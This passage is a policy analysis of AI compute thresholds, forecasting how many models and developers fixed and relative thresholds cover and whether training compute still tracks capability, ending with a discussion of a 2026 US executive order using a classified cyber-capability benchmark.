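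### What is at stake in a forecast

The time until compute reaches a given level depends on the growth rate:

years = log(target ÷ starting compute) ÷ log(growth per year)

Gemini Ultra, released in December 2023, used about 5e25 FLOP. A run of 1e27 FLOP would use 20 times as much compute. The dates below are calculated from Epoch's published growth rates using this formula, and are not Epoch's own forecasts.

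| Growth rate used | Years from 5e25 to 1e27 | Date reached |
|---|---|---|
| 3.3x (top ten since 2018, AlphaGo included) | 2.5 | June 2026 |
| 3.7x (older rule) | 2.3 | March 2026 |
| 4.1x (all notable models) | 2.1 | January 2026 |
| 5.3x (running top ten) | 1.8 | September 2025 |
| 10.9x (GPT flagships) | 1.3 | March 2025 |

Switching from the older rule to the running top ten brings the forecast date forward by about six months. That is a small change for a long-range forecast, but it could determine whether a regulator has its rules and staff ready before the first such model arrives. Using the flagship rate would bring the date forward by a year compared with the older rule, but that rate is based on only five models.

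The two main rates were fairly accurate at first. By July 2025, the older rule's rate implied a largest run of about 4e26 FLOP, and the top-ten rate implied about 7e26. Grok 4, released that month, used about 5e26, so both predictions were within a factor of two, which is better than the accuracy of many individual compute estimates. Later forecasts exceeded the largest known run. In 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run, so no known model had reached 1e27 by the dates in the table. Either growth had slowed or developers had trained larger models without disclosing enough for Epoch to estimate their compute.

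Choosing the wrong rule would have caused a much larger forecasting error in 2020. Using only data from before GPT-3, Epoch AI found growth of 3.2x a year for all notable models and 6.9x for the running top ten. Applied to GPT-3's compute, these rates give about 2e25 FLOP and almost 3e26 FLOP for the largest model in December 2023, a 15-fold difference. Gemini Ultra's compute fell between the two estimates. Epoch's own test used rates of 4x and 5x and came much closer, with 4e25 and 8e25 FLOP, but those rates came from data that already included Gemini Ultra.

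Cost forecasts are just as sensitive to the rule. Cottier and colleagues estimated that GPT-4 cost $40 million to train on their measure, and projected a $1 billion training run by the start of 2027. At the rate of 3.0x a year they found without TPUs, the same calculation gives early 2026. At 26% a year, the bottom of the range in Epoch's interactive model, the cost would take 14 years to rise from $40 million to $1 billion.

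Compute growth may also slow because training runs stop getting longer, which no selection rule can capture. Epoch AI found that training time for the top five language models had grown 1.4x a year since 2020. It also estimated that runs longer than about nine months don't make economic sense, since a developer that waits can use better chips and methods. On current trends, the longest runs will reach that limit around 2027, though possibly as late as 2029. If training time then stops growing and nothing else changes, compute growth of 5x a year would fall to about 3.6x. Switching from the running top ten to the older rule lowers measured growth by about as much. Developers could offset the slowdown by using more chips, in larger clusters or across several sites.

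## How many models and developers each rule covers

As training compute grows, a fixed threshold covers more models every year. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning forecast how many models such thresholds will cover. They estimated how much compute the world would use for AI, then worked out how many models of each size that would allow.

### A forecast from total compute

Their method has five steps:

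1. Project the total compute used for AI. Training compute in Epoch AI's data grew 6.3x a year from 2017 to 2023, but a forecast by Romeo Dean has all AI computing growing only 3.4x a year. Kumar and Manning give Dean's figure three times as much weight, which produces 4.1x.
2. Take the share that goes into training released models. They assume 40% in 2025 and 2026 and 30% in 2027 and 2028, with the rest going to research experiments and to running models for users.
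3. Set the size of each year's largest training run, at between 5% and 50% of that year's training compute. GPT-3 took 46% of the total in 2020, and Google's Minerva took 15% in 2022.
4. Divide the training compute among models of different sizes. In 2023, models within one order of magnitude of the largest used about 90% of it, and models in the next order of magnitude down used about 9%.
5. Fill each size range with randomly drawn models until its compute runs out, then count the models above each threshold.

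They ran this 1,000 times with different values for the uncertain inputs. The table gives the median forecast, with the 90% range in brackets. The first three rows are running totals, and the last counts only the models released that year.

| Models counted | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 1e25 FLOP, total by year's end | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 117 (76–201) | 165 (103–306) |
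| Above 1e26 FLOP, total by year's end | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 47 (27–81) | 81 (45–148) |
| Above 1e27 FLOP, total by year's end | 0 | 2 (0–5) | 10 (1–20) | 27 (9–56) |
| Within one order of magnitude of the largest run, new that year | 14 (7–25) | 15 (6–29) | 16 (7–31) | 15 (7–35) |

A fair comparison of the fixed and relative thresholds counts only new models. The medians imply 22 new models above 1e25 FLOP in 2025 and 48 in 2028, while the relative threshold consistently covers 14 to 16 new models a year.

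That stability follows almost entirely from the third step. Suppose the models in the top order of magnitude are spread evenly on a log scale. Their average compute is then about 0.39 times that of the largest run. If they share 90% of all training compute and the largest run takes a share s of it:

number of models ≈ 0.9 ÷ (0.39 × s) ≈ 2.3 ÷ s

Total compute cancels out of the formula, so the number of models doesn't grow with it. When the largest run's share of all training compute, s, is 16%, the middle of the assumed range on a log scale, the formula gives 14 or 15 models, close to the published median. If the share were half, the formula would give about five. The forecast is therefore stable only if the largest run's share is, and in Epoch's data that share fell from 46% in 2020 to 10% in 2024.

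Kumar and Manning also ran their method for 2020 to 2023, and every actual count fell inside its 90% range. This is limited support for the method, because they had fitted it to data from 2017 to 2023, which includes those years. The medians for the relative threshold were sometimes far off. In 2021, for example, 19 models came within one order of magnitude of the largest run, but the median estimate was 9.

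### A forecast from the largest training run

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) instead starts by projecting the compute of the largest training run, multiplying hardware spending by computing power per dollar and the length of the run. In the median scenario, the largest run's compute grows 4.6x a year, and the run uses a $200 billion cluster by 2030. Notable model releases grow 18% a year, to 162 in 2030. Epoch then draws each model's training compute from the historical distribution, adjusted so that 11 of the 162 use more than a tenth of the largest run's compute.

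In the median scenario, about 30 notable models exceed 1e26 FLOP by the start of 2027, 80 by 2028 and over 200 by the start of 2030. The count by 2030 is 61 in a conservative scenario, in which investment levels off, and 528 in an aggressive one.

Part of the gap between the two headline figures, 81 and over 200, arises because the second is for a year later. For the end of 2026 the forecasts are 24 and 30, a small difference given the uncertainty. For the end of 2027 they are 47 and 80, with Epoch's 80 near the top of Kumar and Manning's range.

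Much of the remaining gap probably comes from how each method treats models below the frontier. Kumar and Manning's method puts roughly the same number of models in every order of magnitude of training compute. In Epoch AI's distribution, most models are well below the frontier, and by 2030 an average notable model uses about 1e26 FLOP. The threshold is then in the range where models are most numerous, so the count rises quickly. Kumar and Manning also work within a fixed compute budget, and they cut training's share of it in 2027. Epoch checked only afterwards whether the world could supply enough electricity for all its projected models. It couldn't, so Epoch lowered its 2030 investment figure from about $300 billion to $200 billion.

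Epoch AI tested its approach more strictly by using data up to 2022 to predict the number of new models in 2024. Across four high thresholds, the predictions were off by five models on average. With data only up to 2019, they were off by 8.5.

### The forecasts against the record

Both forecasts were reasonably accurate at 1e25 FLOP. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models at or above that threshold and another 22 that it thought were below it but could not rule out. Kumar and Manning's range for the end of the year was 32 to 64. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that tens more models were likely to cross the threshold within months, which fits Kumar and Manning's median of 32 new models for the year.

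Fewer models are known to exceed 1e26 FLOP than forecasts predicted. Epoch's median forecast was ten models by 2026, and Kumar and Manning's was seven. By July 2025, only three models, Grok-3, Claude Opus 4 and Grok 4, had public estimates above the threshold. In October, WilmerHale's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB-53)* (2025) noted that few companies had publicly disclosed crossing it.

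The gap has probably widened since. If the largest training run grew 4.6x a year from Grok-3, it would reach about 7e27 FLOP by December 2026, but the largest that Epoch AI lists is still Grok 4, at 5e26. Some larger runs may be undisclosed, and developers may also have used their compute differently. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, the big companies put a lot of it into experiments to find better training methods before committing to long runs.

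### Six rules applied to one year's models

The table below applies the rules to 15 models released between mid-July 2024 and mid-July 2025. Epoch AI published the compute figures for all of them except DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-1.7B, whose figures are calculated from their parameter and training token counts. All 15 models exceed 1e23 FLOP, so the table has no column for that threshold.

"Top ten" means the model ranked in the top ten by compute on its release date, counting earlier models such as GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra. "Near record" means it used at least a tenth of the compute of the largest model released by then. "Leader" means it was its developer's largest model of the year. Compute is in units of 1e25 FLOP.

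| Model | Developer | Released | Compute | Above 1e25 | Above 1e26 | Top ten | Near record | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | Jul 2024 | 3.8 | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Mistral Large 2 | Mistral | Jul 2024 | 2.1 | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Grok-2 | xAI | Aug 2024 | 3.0 | yes | no | yes | yes | no |
| GLM-4-Plus | Zhipu | Aug 2024 | 3.6 | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
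| Qwen2.5-72B | Alibaba | Sep 2024 | 0.79 | no | no | no | yes | yes |
| Doubao-pro | ByteDance | Oct 2024 | 2.5 | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | Dec 2024 | 0.33 | no | no | no | no | yes |
| Grok-3 | xAI | Feb 2025 | 46 | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | Feb 2025 | 3.4 | yes | no | yes | no | no |
| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | Feb 2025 | 6.4 | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
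| Pangu Ultra | Huawei | Apr 2025 | 1.1 | yes | no | no | no | yes |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Alibaba | Apr 2025 | 0.037 | no | no | no | no | no |
| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | May 2025 | 15 | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Anthropic | May 2025 | 5.0 | yes | no | yes | yes | no |
| Grok 4 | xAI | Jul 2025 | 50 | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The totals are:

| Rule | Models | Developers | Countries |
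|---|---|---|---|
| Above 1e23 FLOP | 15 | 10 | US, China, France |
| Above 1e25 FLOP | 12 | 8 | US, China, France |
| Above 1e26 FLOP | 3 | 2 | US |
| Running top ten | 11 | 7 | US, China, France |
| Within one order of magnitude of the record | 11 | 8 | US, China, France |
| One model per developer | 10 | 10 | US, China, France |

Only Claude Opus 4 and Grok 4 qualify under all six rules. The top-ten and near-record rules each select 11 models, ten of which are the same. Only the top-ten rule selects Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and only the near-record rule selects Qwen2.5-72B. Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranked seventh but missed the near-record threshold because Grok-3, released a week earlier, had raised it from 5e24 to 4.6e25 FLOP. Qwen2.5-72B used less than a quarter as much compute as Claude 3.7 Sonnet but met the threshold because it came out five months earlier. Claude 3.7 Sonnet would also have met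 it if a regulator had updated the threshold only once a quarter.

A model that stays above a fixed threshold can drop out of a compute ranking as developers train other models with more compute. Pangu Ultra, at 1.1e25 FLOP, is above the European threshold and would have ranked seventh in April 2024. A year later it would have missed the top ten, because tenth place required 2.5e25 FLOP.

Choosing one model per developer covers the most companies with the fewest models. The ten models differ widely in compute, though, with Grok 4 using about 150 times as much as DeepSeek-V3. The count of ten also treats every company as a major developer, and a stricter list of developers would reduce it.

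The count for the American threshold of 1e26 FLOP is the least certain. Epoch AI thinks Claude Opus 4 probably used between 5e25 and 2e26 FLOP, so it may be below the threshold. Epoch's list puts GPT-4.5 at 6.4e25 FLOP, but the tenfold increase over GPT-4 cited earlier would put it above the threshold, at about 2e26. Depending on which estimates are right, the threshold covers one, two or three of these developers.

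Google is missing from the table. It released Gemini 2.0 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro and two large video models during the year. Epoch believes that all four exceeded 1e25 FLOP but has no figure for any of them. The same is true of OpenAI's o1, o3, GPT-4.1 and Sora. If all eight used more than 5e25 FLOP, Claude Sonnet 4 would drop from fourth place to twelfth, out of the top ten. A developer-leader rule works better when figures are missing, because anyone can name Google's flagship without knowing how much compute it used.

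### Small models, foreign models and modified models

Public counts are much less complete at low thresholds. When Epoch AI made its projection, at least 324 models probably exceeded 1e23 FLOP. Only 156 were notable, and 84 of those had a specific compute estimate. A projection based on those 84 could be too low by a factor of four, so neither forecast is a good guide to how many companies the EU's lower tier will cover.

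Far fewer models are covered by the training-data summaries that the EU requires providers of general-purpose models to publish. In August 2026, AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported 39 summaries and judged that another 20 models should have had one. Even together, these 59 models are less than a fifth of the number Epoch knew about more than a year earlier. Part of the difference arises because some older models have until 2027 to comply and models not offered in the EU are exempt, and some of it may be due to non-compliance. The lab found a summary from only one Chinese provider, MiniMax, and none from DeepSeek, Alibaba or Huawei.

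The number of models a rule covers also depends on what is treated as one model. AI Accountability Lab found that Google had published one document for a whole family of models, while Anthropic and Mistral published a separate one for each model. OpenAI had a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but none for GPT-5.6 Sol. If the two share a base model, one summary may be enough.

Epoch AI counts each large training run once, so DeepSeek-V3 and the reasoning model built on it are a single entry. Kumar and Manning warn that this method could undercount for legal purposes, because companies that modify someone else's model may also have duties. But under the Commission's guidelines, a modified model counts as a separate model only if the modification used more than a third of the original's training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, that is about 1.3e25 FLOP, which is more than Huawei used to train Pangu Ultra,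 and few companies that adapt other people's models will use that much.

California's approach could also increase the count. WilmerHale explains that compute used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning counts towards the 1e26 threshold. A developer whose initial training run stayed just below the threshold can therefore cross it later.

### Staff and paperwork

The number of developers also matters to a regulator, and it has grown much more slowly than the number of models. The 33 models on Epoch AI's 2025 list came from 12 developers, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic built 19 of them. One company's models can share a safety framework and a security team, so its later models take less work to oversee than its first.

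The independent experts who led the drafting of the EU's safety rules for advanced models had assumed that a similar number, 5 to 15 providers, would have these duties. In their statement, published with the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* in July 2025, they also said they feared that the 1e25 threshold would soon cover hundreds of models, and they wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people. More than a year later, the unit had about 40, according to a New York Times report summarised by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*.

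Suppose four people need three months to review a new model. A unit of 40 could then review 40 models a year. Kumar and Manning's medians imply 40 new models above 1e25 FLOP in 2027 and 48 in 2028, so the unit would fall behind in the second year even if it did nothing else. A staff of 100 could keep up with the median, but not with the high end of the forecast, which adds 105 models in 2028. If the threshold were instead one order of magnitude below the largest training run, 40 people would be more than enough.

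The Commission sent its first formal requests for information in August 2026. Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen, quoted in TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*, said that safety questions went to about ten companies with the most advanced models, and copyright questions to about 20. Those figures roughly match the total of more than 30 companies in Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026), but Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives more than 30 for the copyright group alone. It says the safety questions covered security, independent evaluations and monitoring after release. Although the Act's threshold is fixed, the Commission sent its first safety questions to roughly the companies that a rule based on leading developers would pick.

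California has less of a problem for now. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* says the law affects only a handful of actors, but it also reports a worry that companies will deliberately keep their models just under 1e26 FLOP. If they do, the official count will be misleadingly low because it will exclude those models.

### Should coverage grow?

Maldonado considers the growth in the number of covered models a fault. Lawmakers set the 1e26 threshold to cover a few exceptional systems, but Epoch projects that it will cover a couple of hundred. She objects that this imposes costs on developers of harmless models and blurs the difference between frontier models and other capable ones.

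The experts who drafted the EU's safety rules reached a similar conclusion from the text of the AI Act, which ties systemic risk to the capabilities of the most advanced models. They suggested that the Commission raise the threshold, give companies a quick way to contest it, or announce that it would enforce the duties only for risks specific to the frontier. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany also wanted a higher threshold, but mainly to spare their own companies.

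The case for letting coverage grow is that a dangerous ability remains dangerous when many models have it. Better algorithms strengthen this case, since Epoch AI cites estimates that they make training compute 1.8 to 5.3 times as effective each year. At those rates, a model trained with 1e26 FLOP in 2028 would match one trained with between 6e26 and 1.5e28 FLOP using 2025 methods. Even the low figure exceeds Grok 4's training compute. The models that cross the threshold in 2028 may be unexceptional for their time, but they will probably be more capable than the ones the American laws first covered. Maldonado is right that the category becomes less exclusive, but the models in it may still be dangerous.

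Kumar and Manning think the choice between fixed and relative thresholds depends partly on whether risk comes from the absolute amount of compute or from a model's position relative to the frontier. The answer may differ from one risk to another. If anyone can already download a model that gives useful help with a cyberattack, strict duties on the next developer to reach that level will prevent little misuse. But each additional company with a powerful model adds another place where an accident or theft can happen. Covering more models over time therefore makes more sense for duties such as reporting incidents and securing models than for repeating an expensive evaluation on a model similar to many already evaluated.

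## Whether training compute still identifies the most capable models

Fixed thresholds and compute rankings rely on the assumption that more training compute produces a more capable model. Critics say this link is weakening. If a model trained with modest compute can match the leading models, a fixed threshold will miss it and a ranking will place it too low. The developer-leader rule has the same problem if a researcher uses compute to pick each company's leading model.

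Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. She pointed to small models that beat much larger ones. Falcon 180B, for example, came out in 2023 with 180 billion parameters. Seven months later, Meta released Llama 3 8B, which outperformed it with 8 billion.

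Developers can get more from the same training compute by improving their algorithms, cleaning their data, distilling a large model into a small one, or having the finished model write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. Generating a token takes about two operations per active parameter, so a model with 100 billion active parameters that writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning uses about 2e15 FLOP on one answer. Training compute excludes these operations, however much they improve the answer.

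Hooker's example is less dramatic when measured in compute. Falcon 180B was trained on 3.5 trillion tokens and Llama 3 8B on 15 trillion, so the usual formula gives 3.8e24 and 7.2e23 FLOP respectively. Falcon is 22 times larger but used only about five times as much compute, though that is still a large reduction in seven months.

Defenders of compute can also reply that large developers benefit from better methods. If a new technique makes training five times as efficient, a company training with 1e26 FLOP can use it just as a company training with 1e24 can. The largest run should then still produce the best model, even though the compute needed for any given ability falls. This argument supports rankings more than fixed thresholds, and it fails if the leading developers stop putting their compute into ever larger runs. Heim and Koessler make a more modest case for compute, as an initial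 filter only. Hooker did not reject compute altogether, and suggested thresholds that change as the field does, combined with other measures of risk.

### Compute and test scores across 809 models

Some of the best recent evidence for compute comes from Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* They collected the training compute and test scores of 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. The test was MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, with scores adjusted so that random guessing earns zero. They left out reasoning models because they had no data on the compute those models spend on answering. They then fitted this equation:

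log-odds of score = constant + b × log compute + period effect + developer effect + remainder

The log-odds of a score is the natural logarithm of the score divided by one minus the score. The logarithm of compute is in base ten, so b is the gain in log-odds from ten times as much compute. The period effect captures methods that the whole field shares, and the developer effect captures what one company does better than others. The remainder is specific to a single model. Mertens and colleagues estimate b at 0.79, so a model scoring 50% would reach about 69% with ten times the compute and no other change.

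They conclude that compute explains 80–90% of performance at the frontier. That figure rests on only two models. Llama 2 70B, the best model at the start of the period they studied, scored 30.2%, and by their equation compute accounts for 77% of its performance. GPT-4.5, the best at the end, scored 84.6%, with compute accounting for 88%.

The compute figure for GPT-4.5 is doubtful. Mertens and colleagues use about 4e27 FLOP, an outside estimate from the website LifeArchitect.ai. That is eight times Epoch AI's figure for Grok 4, the largest training run Epoch knows of. The table below breaks down the gain between the two models by source. The first column of numbers comes from the paper, and the others apply the paper's equation to the two lower GPT-4.5 estimates discussed earlier.

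| Source of the gain (log-odds) | GPT-4.5 at 4e27 FLOP | At 2e26 FLOP | At 6.4e25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| More compute | +2.9 | +1.9 | +1.5 |
| Shared methods | +0.7 | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Developer's own methods | +0.3 | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| Peculiar to the model | −1.3 | −0.3 | +0.1 |
| Total | +2.5 | +2.5 | +2.5 |

Some columns do not add up exactly because of rounding. With the lower estimates, compute accounts for about 75% or 59% of the gain, which still makes it the largest source, but by a smaller margin. The paper's very large negative figure for GPT-4.5 also falls almost to zero, which suggests the original estimate was too high. Mertens and colleagues repeated their analysis without the LifeArchitect figures and still found that compute was the main source of progress at the frontier.

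Their other results suggest a smaller role for compute. Among the 61 largest models from major developers, ten times as much compute adds only 0.47 to the log-odds, compared with 1.10 among the 61 smaller ones. If the 0.47 figure applied to the whole increase in compute from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5, and GPT-4.5 used 2e26 FLOP, compute would explain less than half of the gain. The 0.47 figure is estimated from few models, but these matter most for defining the frontier.

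Across all 809 models, compute explains only 32% of the variation in scores. Developers' own methods explain about 14%, and almost half is specific to individual models. Even after allowing for release date and developer, a model near the top of the efficiency range would score as well as one near the bottom trained with 41 times as much compute. So a model trained with ten times as much compute as another isn't reliably the better one. Compute is a much better guide when the difference is a thousandfold, as it often is in this dataset.

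The training compute needed to reach a modest score also fell quickly. In early 2023, the least compute a major developer had used to score at least 15% was about 1.3e23 FLOP, for Google's Flan-UL2. By the end of the period, Nvidia's Minitron 4B had reached 15% with about 2.5e21 FLOP, a fiftieth as much. When Mertens and colleagues included small developers, the reduction was almost 8,000-fold.

Distillation complicates this comparison. Nvidia made Minitron 4B by pruning and distilling Nemotron-4 15B, which has 15 billion parameters and was trained on 8 trillion tokens. By the usual formula, training the larger model took about 7e23 FLOP, more than Flan-UL2 used. The small model needed little compute only because Nvidia had already trained the large one. Training compute is therefore a better guide to who can reach an ability first than to who can reach it afterwards. Distillation does not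 explain every efficient model, however. Epoch AI quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that training Claude 3.5 Sonnet did not involve a larger or more expensive model in any way.

### GPT-5 and the models of 2026

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5 that August. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), GPT-5 outperformed GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks, including coding and search, but very likely used less training compute. OpenAI had not published the training compute of either model, so Epoch inferred which used more.

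Epoch AI attributes the reversal to reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. Until about September 2024, developers typically used 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for all later training. The new reasoning methods then let developers cut pre-training compute about tenfold and get the same performance. In Epoch's illustration, a model with $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of later training using the new methods matches one with $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of later training without them. The tenfold figure is rough and depends on the benchmark.

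OpenAI could have applied the same methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch thinks OpenAI didn't do this because it would have needed more time, experiments and training data than the company had while competitors were catching up. GPT-5 probably took more total compute than GPT-4.5 when experiments are included. A spending threshold would count those experiments.

A 2025 sample of each leading developer's top model would therefore include GPT-4.5 if models were ranked by compute, or GPT-5 if they were ranked by capability. Josh You of Epoch AI, quoted in Transformer, also believes that OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from Anthropic.

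Like GPT-5, most state-of-the-art models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times GPT-4's training compute, as Epoch AI notes, although the compute used in the largest runs was growing 5x a year. Three times GPT-4's compute is about 6e25 FLOP, so most of these models were below the American threshold of 1e26. One of Epoch's examples is Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which fell below the near-record threshold in the comparison of 15 models. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth used more than three times GPT-4's compute but did not clearly beat the best models from other companies.

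Epoch AI expected the pattern to be temporary. Reasoning training used little compute at first, so developers could scale it up very quickly, by one estimate tenfold every four months. At that rate, reasoning training that started at 1% of pre-training compute would match pre-training after eight months. From then on, tripling it would require a substantial increase in total training compute. Epoch therefore predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5. If so, total training compute may become a better guide to capability again, provided the count includes reinforcement learning.

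Public data can't yet show whether training compute still identifies the most capable models. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led Epoch AI's capability index, which combines many benchmarks, with a score of 166, according to Epoch's *Data Insights*. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol 162. But the largest training run that Epoch could estimate was still Grok 4's, from July 2025, so a ranking based on known compute would put a model more than a year old in first place. GPT-6 Astra may have used far more compute than Grok 4, or OpenAI may have used better methods.

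A commenter in the forum discussion *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws* suggests that notably larger models returned in late 2025, probably with Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, and that their size suits training with 10 to 25 times GPT-4's compute. That would be 2e26 to 5e26 FLOP, close to Grok 4's. This is speculation, but it would fit Epoch's prediction that compute would start growing again.

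### How fast a fixed ability gets cheaper

The 809-model study also gives a recent estimate of algorithmic progress. The period effect for models released between July 2024 and March 2025 is 0.692. Dividing by b converts it into an equivalent amount of compute:

10^(0.692 ÷ 0.789) ≈ 7.5

A developer in the first period, October 2022 to September 2023, would therefore have needed 7.5 times as much compute to reach the same score. The midpoints of the two periods are 19 or 20 months apart, so shared methods reduced the compute needed by a factor of roughly 3.5 a year. Mertens and colleagues also found an 11-fold gain on a set of difficult mathematics problems, or a factor of about 4.4 a year.

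The table starts with an ability that takes 1e26 FLOP to reach today. It applies these rates and the older estimate that the compute needed halves every nine months.

| Yearly reduction | After 1 year (FLOP) | After 2 years | After 3 years | Time to fall to 1e25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5x (halving every nine months) | 4.0e25 | 1.6e25 | 6e24 | 30 months |
| 3.5x (MMLU-Pro) | 2.9e25 | 8e24 | 2.4e24 | 22 months |
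| 4.4x (mathematics) | 2.3e25 | 5e24 | 1.2e24 | 19 months |

At any of these rates, a model as capable as one trained with 1e26 FLOP today could fall below California's threshold almost immediately and would fall below the EU's in about two years.

These rates may not last. In the MMLU-Pro data, all the measured gain came between the first period and the middle one. The estimate for the last period is slightly lower than the middle one, although the margins of error are wide enough to allow some progress. The rates also exclude gains that a developer keeps to itself and reasoning methods, which Epoch thinks cut pre-training compute by another factor of ten. For a company that uses both, the compute needed for a fixed ability probably fell faster than the table shows.

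Efficiency gains and compute growth can be compared because both raise performance in this equation. If the largest runs grow 5x a year and shared methods improve 3.5x, compute provides about 56% of the combined yearly gain on a logarithmic scale. That is well below the paper's 80–90%, mainly because its figure for GPT-4.5 implies that frontier compute grew nearly 5,000-fold in two years. Compute is still the larger contributor, which supports using it to predict which companies will be near the frontier, but it is a poor measure of what a model below a given threshold can do.

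### The case for defining the frontier by capability

A capability-based definition avoids these problems because it measures what the law is meant to address. A model that can help somebody break into a hospital's computers poses the same risk to the hospital whether that ability comes from a huge training run, distillation or a long chain of reasoning.

The EU AI Act already has a definition based on capabilities. It covers models with "high-impact capabilities", which a model over the compute threshold is only presumed to have. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* predicts that the threshold will matter more in practice than the word "presumption" suggests, because the AI Office will use it to decide which models to examine. The Act counts the cumulative compute used for training, and according to the paper, this wording probably can't be read to cover what makes reasoning models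 capable. The Commission could instead designate leading models individually, which is practical while a few well-known companies lead but less so if many smaller ones can match them.

Supporters of a capability test also want regular updates. In comments on a draft report by a California working group on frontier models, the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) described updating as perhaps the most important element of an AI policy. Without updates, a law can keep burdening large models that have proved manageable while missing smaller ones made dangerous by distillation or by compute used at answer time. Both errors can occur at once, and raising or lowering a single compute threshold would make one of them worse. New tests could correct both, which is the strongest reason for Maldonado's proposal that a federal body maintain a capability-based definition.

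The AI Incident Reporting Act, a bill introduced in Congress by Representative Nate Moran, uses a capability-based threshold, according to the blogger thezvi. *The Once And Future Fable #5*, thezvi's post, calls this approach "tricky but in theory great".

In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had breakthrough hacking abilities. According to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, that announcement led to the federal order of June 2026. Officials were worried about what the model could do to computer networks, and they could have learned little about that from a FLOP count. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reports that in July Google gave the government early access to a model called 3.5 Flash Cyber. Google uses the name Flash for its smaller,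 faster models, which a compute ranking is likely to miss.

### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It directs several agencies to develop a classified benchmark of AI models' cyber abilities and to set the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify, after consulting the National Cyber Director and other officials. The benchmark tests only cyber abilities, so a model whose only danger was its knowledge of biology could score low.

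The order also told the agencies to design a voluntary framework within 60 days. Under it, a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development will qualify as a covered model. The developer can also give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other "trusted partners", which the developer can help choose. These partners get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. The order says that this part does not authorise mandatory licensing.

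Companies soon came under some pressure to follow the voluntary scheme. On 12 June, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which took them off the market for 19 days. Two weeks later, at the government's request, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners. It released the model broadly in July after officials approved. The Center for American Progress says this is in effect a licensing system, because other companies have seen what may happen if they refuse. It accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but objects that Congress never authorised such a system.

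The administration finished the framework by its early August deadline but did not publish it. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) notes that outside observers had expected to see it, because the order classifies the benchmark and the threshold but not the framework. A White House official said that being unclassified did not mean the administration would broadcast it to everyone. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft.

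The known details come from people who attended briefings. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the framework covers only closed-source models that are state-of-the-art and pose a risk to national security. The framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". During the 30-day review, the model would be kept in a high-security environment with detailed access logs, and employees would have limited access to it. Officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible.

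These reported terms weaken the capability test in two ways. The words "state-of-the-art" make the definition relative again, so a closed model that could break into important networks might stop qualifying once better models came out, even though the networks were no safer. The framework also excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download, however capable they are. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the best open-weight model was six to seven months behind closed models in cyber abilities. If that gap holds, an ability that brings a closed model into the framework today will be available in an open model, without review, by the middle of 2027. A voluntary American scheme may have little influence over Chinese developers of open models, but that doesn't justify leaving out American ones.

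People who otherwise disagree about regulation criticised the secrecy. Forlini quotes Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Americans for Responsible Innovation, which favours stronger federal rules, said a rulebook known only to tech companies doesn't work. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who worries about overregulation, expected something more arbitrary and burdensome than the Biden administration's approach.

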